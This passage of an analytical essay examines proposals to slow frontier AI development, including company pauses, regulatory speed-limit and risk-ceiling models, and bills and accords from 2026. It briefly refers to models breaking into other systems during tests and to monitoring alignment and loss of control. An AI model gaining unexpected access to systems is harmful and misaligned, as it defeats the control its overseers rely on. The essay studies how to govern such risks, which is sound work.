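The same delay also holds back more progress than it used to. The Associated Press reported that METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a 12-week delay would have the year before. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, cited by Tech Trenches, the equivalent is about 8 to 18 weeks. Safety researchers still gain only six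 weeks' worth of work, unless AI speeds them up as well.

Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, although an index provider was also adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Anthropic was still selling recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. A training delay reduces sales only when the next model arrives late, so any lost sales would not appear until well into 2027. The decision to hold back Mythos Preview probably hurt Anthropic more. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had likely given up a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so.

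### Whether companies should slow down

Anthropic and OpenAI announced pauses in the same month of 2026 after similar incidents, but each stopped on its own date and for its own reasons. No common finding obliged both to stop, and they had no agreed test for when either would resume. This supports the claim in Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that company policies leave too little room for coordination. As Mengesha argues, a developer that is unsure how others will respond has less reason to stop. Announcing a pause reduces that uncertainty only slightly when nobody outside the company can check the dates.

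Amodei hopes that competition will spread good practice, which he calls a "race to the top". *Don't rely on a race to the top* objects that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Customers punish companies for unreliable models, so companies hurry to fix them. This pressure gives much weaker protection against a rare disaster, because one careless company is enough to cause one and customers may see no warning.

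Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, questions the reasoning behind Amodei's approach. He agrees that carelessness makes AI more dangerous and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But he thinks Amodei assumes, without argument, that good engineering and moderate caution will also be enough for much more powerful systems. If they are not, a company that tries to raise everyone's standards by leading the race also makes everyone go faster, and the standards are still too low.

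His criticism also applies to Amodei's most general stopping rule, which is that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover this, or why it would then stop. The promise has no threshold or test that a rival or regulator could check. On the same day as the second essay, OpenAI made a similar promise that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Tech Trenches notes that this promise came without a numeric threshold, a timeline or anyone to enforce it.

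Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. In his second essay, Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone paused. In January, however, he had agreed with Demis Hassabis that a pause by all competitors would be better if they could enforce it. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he had a short pause in mind in January.

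Other critics think an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary. Mark Zuckerberg implied this in September, noting that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If every developer did the same whenever it found a problem, there would be less need for a common pace. But this depends on each developer finding the problem in time and accepting the disadvantage of delaying alone, which the race models described earlier give good reasons to doubt.

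President Trump rejected a slowdown on different grounds, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Both governments therefore saw the proposal partly as a move in a contest between states. On Trump's concern about losing the race, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that limits on US companies' computing power or research methods would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

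A slowdown would also delay benefits. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* raises the question of how much an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures. Fist and Khan take this concern seriously, and think that with enough preparation society might manage the risks even if AI advances faster than it does now. They still favour preparing for a slowdown, through measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

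Part of the disagreement is about what pace would count as slow. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz argues that most of the letter's signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents want it to, and are trying to prevent a far more extreme acceleration. If he is right, many opponents could accept a limit that applied only when AI began to automate its own development. The 14-day wait is a limit of this kind, since it imposes little burden until then.

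Such a limit would be hard to verify from outside. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares it with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. A data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering customers' questions. Evaluators inside the company could tell the difference. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says neither has given them full employee access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

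The 14-day wait would be a good first test of what evaluators can do with the access they have. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety research from the wait, and it alone currently decides which projects qualify. Tech Trenches points out that the essay contains no promise that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of which jobs used the new model. An embedded evaluator could keep that record without revealing how the model works, and competitors would then have some evidence that Anthropic had followed its rule.

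## Regulation that does not depend on knowing the right model

A company can loosen its own stopping rule, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. A government can make a rule binding, but it usually knows less about a new AI model than the company that built it. It also can't tell what the company will learn as development continues, or whether anyone will discover a danger in time. Asking the company may not help, because a company that gains from continuing has little reason to report its doubts.

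### A limit that holds however developers learn

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for a rule that works whatever the developer learns. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. The developer advances it in irreversible steps, learns privately along the way, and can stop at any point. Given the same information, the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, perhaps because the developer ignores some of the harm.

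The regulator charges the developer an amount that may depend on how far the developer goes. The regulator doesn't know the developer's learning process, so it judges each scheme by its outcome under the process that would be worst for the regulator. Under this maximin criterion, it chooses the scheme with the best worst-case outcome.

A fixed tax on doing the research at all, together with a hard limit on how far it may go, gives the best guarantee. In the following invented example, the technology has an 80% chance of being beneficial. Each pair gives the payoff if it is beneficial, then the payoff if it is harmful.

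| Development stops after | Developer | Public, before tax | Developer's average | Public's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 10, −5 | 5, −10 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Generation 2 | 20, −15 | 10, −50 | 13 | −2 | 11 |
| Generation 3 | 30, −30 | 15, −150 | 18 | −18 | 0 |

The regulator sets the limit where the total is highest, after generation 2. It sets the tax at 13, the most the developer would pay if it expected to learn nothing. The public then gets 13 − 2 = 11 on average. Without a limit, the developer would go on to generation 3, and even a tax of 18 would only let the public break even.

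The tax is a fixed amount so that it does not affect when the developer stops. If the regulator instead charged 6.5 per generation, a developer that learned nothing would stop after generation 1, and the public would get 8.5 instead of 11. Under a fixed tax, a developer stops early only because it has become pessimistic. The regulator is more cautious than the developer, so it would want to stop too.

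The limit protects the public from what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where good news persuades the developer to continue but would not persuade the regulator. Suppose tests on each generation have a 50% chance of revealing a harmful technology. After two clean results, the chance that the technology is beneficial is 94%. The developer gains from building generation 3 if that chance is above 60%, but the public gains only if it is above 95%. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's worst cases for rules without a limit, bad news is just likely enough that its absence persuades the developer to continue. With some payoffs, the public's expected loss then has no upper bound.

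This protection forgoes large benefits when the developer's optimism is justified. If a perfect test became available after generation 2, it would clear the technology 80% of the time, and generation 3 would then add 10 for the developer and 5 for the public, so the limit gives up 12 on average. The regulator cannot avoid this loss by trusting the developer's confidence, but it can adjust the limit when its own evidence changes. Public spending on independent tests would therefore reduce this loss.

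The rule still needs a starting probability and a list of payoffs. It also counts tax revenue as equal to harm avoided. If revenue counted for nothing, the best limit in the example would be after generation 1. This stricter limit is probably better for a catastrophe that money cannot repair.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add learning that comes from waiting, such as the discovery of a side effect that takes years to appear. With this kind of learning, the best guarantee comes from a cap on how far the technology may have advanced by each date. The regulator calculates the cap as if it controlled development itself and had only its own information. Developers may stay below the cap, and they pay no tax if they do. Among the rules with the best guarantee when the developer's preferences are also unknown, this is the only one that the regulator would never have reason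 to replace partway through. This is useful, given how often companies have revised their own rules. The paper leaves open where the cap should be, who should set it, and how to enforce it.

### Limiting danger or limiting delay

A regulator might promise the public that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that development will not fall so far behind schedule that a foreign rival takes the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether the regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

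A ceiling limits the danger but lets the delay vary. In Gan's example, keeping to the ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if half as productive, and 52 months if a quarter as productive. A deadline limits the delay, but the danger then depends on what safety research achieves in that time.

The example uses the same AI Futures Project scenario as Gan's race model, with 18 months of development at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project suggested a hazard ceiling of 1% a month per company. Gan uses about 1.6%, which gives three companies a combined ceiling of 0.0492 a month. Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the combined ceiling. Safety research must halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If companies used all their computing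 power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 months.

The deadline allows a 12-month delay, for a total of 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2/30), no rule can guarantee that both the deadline and the ceiling are met. If the ceiling were exactly 1% per company, the final model would be at 94 times the ceiling. Companies would then need about 6.6 halvings, which would take at least 19.3 months, and safety research would have to be at least 64% as productive as assumed.

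These minimums leave no computing power for building the next model. Gan therefore also tests a "learn-then-replay" policy, in which companies use all their computing power for safety research for the first 12 months. By then their computing power has quadrupled, so they can repeat the original development path with 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and they use the rest for safety. Both promises hold if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. Between 57% and 69%, Gan does not know whether any policy would work.

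At 69%, the policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and they get no service for the first 30 months. As in Gan's race model, companies with so little to sell might be unable to pay for the assumed growth in computing power. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed level, 7.5 months of initial research would be enough. Companies could then serve customers with 39% of their computing power while development resumed, and the five-year loss would be 4.1%.

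A monthly ceiling can also permit a high total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe. The risk under learn-then-replay is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end. To limit the total risk, a regulator could instead set a risk budget for the whole period.

### When to pause for safety research

Gan's race model judged delay by the value of a month, the amount of hazard that it removes. If companies repeat the same development path after a pause, this is:

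value of a month = safety knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − monthly hazard of the current model

At the start of Gan's scenario, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, so a short pause removes hazard at a rate of about 0.117 a month. As development continues, less hazard lies ahead and the current model becomes more dangerous, so by month 15.9 of the 18, a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good.

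A later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings lose their value. The table shows a 12-month pause in which companies move computing power from capability researchers to safety research.

| Productivity of safety research on the final model, relative to the first | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best time to start | Fall in catastrophe risk if the pause starts at once | Fall at the best time |
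|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | At once | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | At once | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| The same | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

If early findings keep their value, even a threefold rise in productivity does not justify waiting. Bostrom's advice to reach the capability quickly and then pause therefore needs a stronger assumption than that researchers will learn more from better models. In Gan's scenario, waiting clearly helps in only one case, and the gain there is small.

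A ceiling on the hazard can change the best date to start a pause. In that last case, with a combined ceiling of 0.15 a month, only a pause starting between months 13.5 and 15.8 meets both the ceiling and the deadline. An earlier pause produces too little lasting protection for the final models, and a later one starts after the hazard has passed the ceiling. The best permitted date is month 13.5, and a pause starting then lowers the risk by 43.2 points.

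### Proposals for law

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's proposals for the United States. Gan tested similar rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works, adjusting the rules' settings each time. The last column shows the range of results.

| Proposal | Example | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
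| Pause improvements to frontier models | All computing power serves customers | 21 to 68 points lower, if the freed computing power goes to safety research |
| Set minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | 15 to 71 points lower |
| Allow only older models in AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months ago | From 12 points higher to 36 points lower |
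| Cap the risk | Below 1% a month for each company | From 24 points higher to 74 points lower |

The last two proposals can raise the risk because most of the delay they cause may come late in development, when companies already have dangerous models. The minimum shares would also raise the risk if safety research achieved nothing. In Gan's main scenario, the increase would be 5.4 points, because companies would spend longer with each model and gain no protection.

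Lifland and colleagues would start with the simplest rules and move towards a cap on risk, which they consider the best system if regulators can run it well. They warn that risk assessment is subjective and leaves more room for government incompetence or malice. Companies would have to publish almost all the code and results from work they count towards the safety share. Auditors would not have to judge whether each project was safety research, because companies would have little reason to count valuable capability work if they had to publish it. The group developed these ideas in less than a week and presents them as tentative.

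Amodei proposed five elements for legislation in his essay of 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe them:

- Companies would assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
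- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access like that of employees.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors.
- The government could stop training or use if a model's capabilities passed set thresholds and its safeguards had not kept up.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. Liability can cover a danger that no legislator foresaw, but it can deter companies only so much because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

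On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an industry-wide limit on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the limit could change as safeguards improve and people become more capable. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

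Of the three proposals, this one is closest to Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive limit, but it does not specify whose evidence can change the limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI leaves enforcement and the role of governments open. If companies could raise the limit whenever they felt confident, the limit would not protect anyone from weak optimism. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested common limits a week earlier but gave no initial level or starting date.

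OpenAI would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores. Nobody has to name a dangerous skill in advance to use this measure. However, Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The omission of reasoning gains is serious because the acceleration Epoch AI found in 2024 came at about the same time as reasoning models.

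Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. A ban would avoid the risk that a regulator loosens its limit too soon, but it would give up all the benefits of such systems even if researchers later learned how to control them. It would also need a test for which systems it covers.

### Laws in force and the White House Accord

The European Union has the broadest powers already in law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able under the EU's AI Act to demand information about general-purpose AI models, evaluate them, require companies to restrict or withdraw them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to cover dangers that no list names. But the rules centre on models that companies put on the EU market, so the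 Commission may learn of a danger only after a model has caused trouble inside a company elsewhere.

State laws in the US concentrate on disclosure. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Illinois's SB 315, New York's RAISE Act and a California law as transparency bills that Anthropic backed. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A regulator can learn about an unexpected capability through disclosure, but needs a further power to stop the model.

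In June 2026, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. Anthropic's proposed federal framework would let an agency block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months. Mandatory tests would cover cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make those dangers worse.

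The White House Accord sets earlier deadlines but weaker obligations. CNA (2026) reported that the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors, and announce how they will monitor alignment and keep models from entering other systems unexpectedly, all by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards would follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. None of these milestones obliges a company to stop training or withdraw a model. The emphasis on unexpected access fits the break-ins of summer 2026, so the Accord is better suited to a repeat of those incidents than to a new kind of danger.

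### How quickly the rules would react

The table compares how quickly different rules could respond if a new model has a dangerous ability that nobody has listed. The first two entries in the last column follow from how the rules work, and the entry for evaluators is a rough judgement.

| Rule | What sets it off | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on scale or perplexity | The model reaches the limit | Immediate at the limit, no response below it |
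| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Every more capable model | Immediate, with 60 to 90 days for tests |
| Evaluators inside the company | Anything they notice | Possibly days, if someone can act on their warning |
| Incident reports in Anthropic's framework | A serious security incident | Up to 15 days for the report |
| Risk reports in Anthropic's framework | The calendar | Up to six months |
| Tests for named dangers | A result on the list | None until someone adds the new danger |

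Under Anthropic's framework, the criteria for which developers are covered would be reviewed at least once a year. If officials also updated the list of dangers only once a year, they could fall far behind, because on AISI's February trend the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year.

Automatic rules respond fastest because nobody has to recognise the danger first, but they also slow down safe models. They would work better combined with rules that rely on judgement. A 60-day wait gives evaluators time to find the unlisted ability, but the company can start using the model on day 61, whatever the evaluators have found, unless an agency can extend the wait. Amodei's proposals include most parts of such a system.

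A waiting period that begins after training would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. To prevent such incidents, a regulator needs authority over training and internal use. Amodei's first and fifth elements would provide that authority, as would Lifland and colleagues' pause.

### Cost, foreign rivals and measurement

A rule that guards against unknown dangers will sometimes delay a harmless and useful model. The loss depends on how much the regulator knows. In Gan's example, raising the lowest plausible productivity of safety research from 69% to 100% of the assumed level cuts the five-year loss from 13% to 4.1%. Common rules can also reduce the loss to each company. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that shared standards would let companies be careful without falling behind rivals.

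US rules would not bind foreign competitors. President Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up to argue for lighter regulation. Amodei would address this risk by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres, and taking stronger measures against distillation. Lifland and colleagues add that slower US progress would leave Chinese companies less to copy.

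The strength of these replies depends on how long a rival needs to catch up. Gan allows a delay of 12 months because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year if the leader stopped. If a rival needed only six months, the minimum productivity would rise from 57% to 72% for keeping both promises, and from 69% to 91% for learn-then-replay. Export controls that slowed rivals would therefore make a strict ceiling easier to keep. If the controls failed, the regulator would have to accept more danger or a greater chance of losing the lead.

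The hardest problem with a ceiling on risk is measuring the risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of estimates of extreme AI risks differ by a factor of about 100. One assessor could therefore put a company's monthly risk at 0.1% and another at 10%, and whether the company met a 1% ceiling would depend mainly on who assessed it.

Auditors can check dates and the use of computing power more easily, though Gan notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research. But these measures are only loosely related to danger. A company could obey a rule on computing power while a new training method made its models much more capable. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose adjusting the minimum shares as measured capabilities change. This is a reasonable start because the government could enforce the shares while assessors learned to estimate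 risk more consistently.
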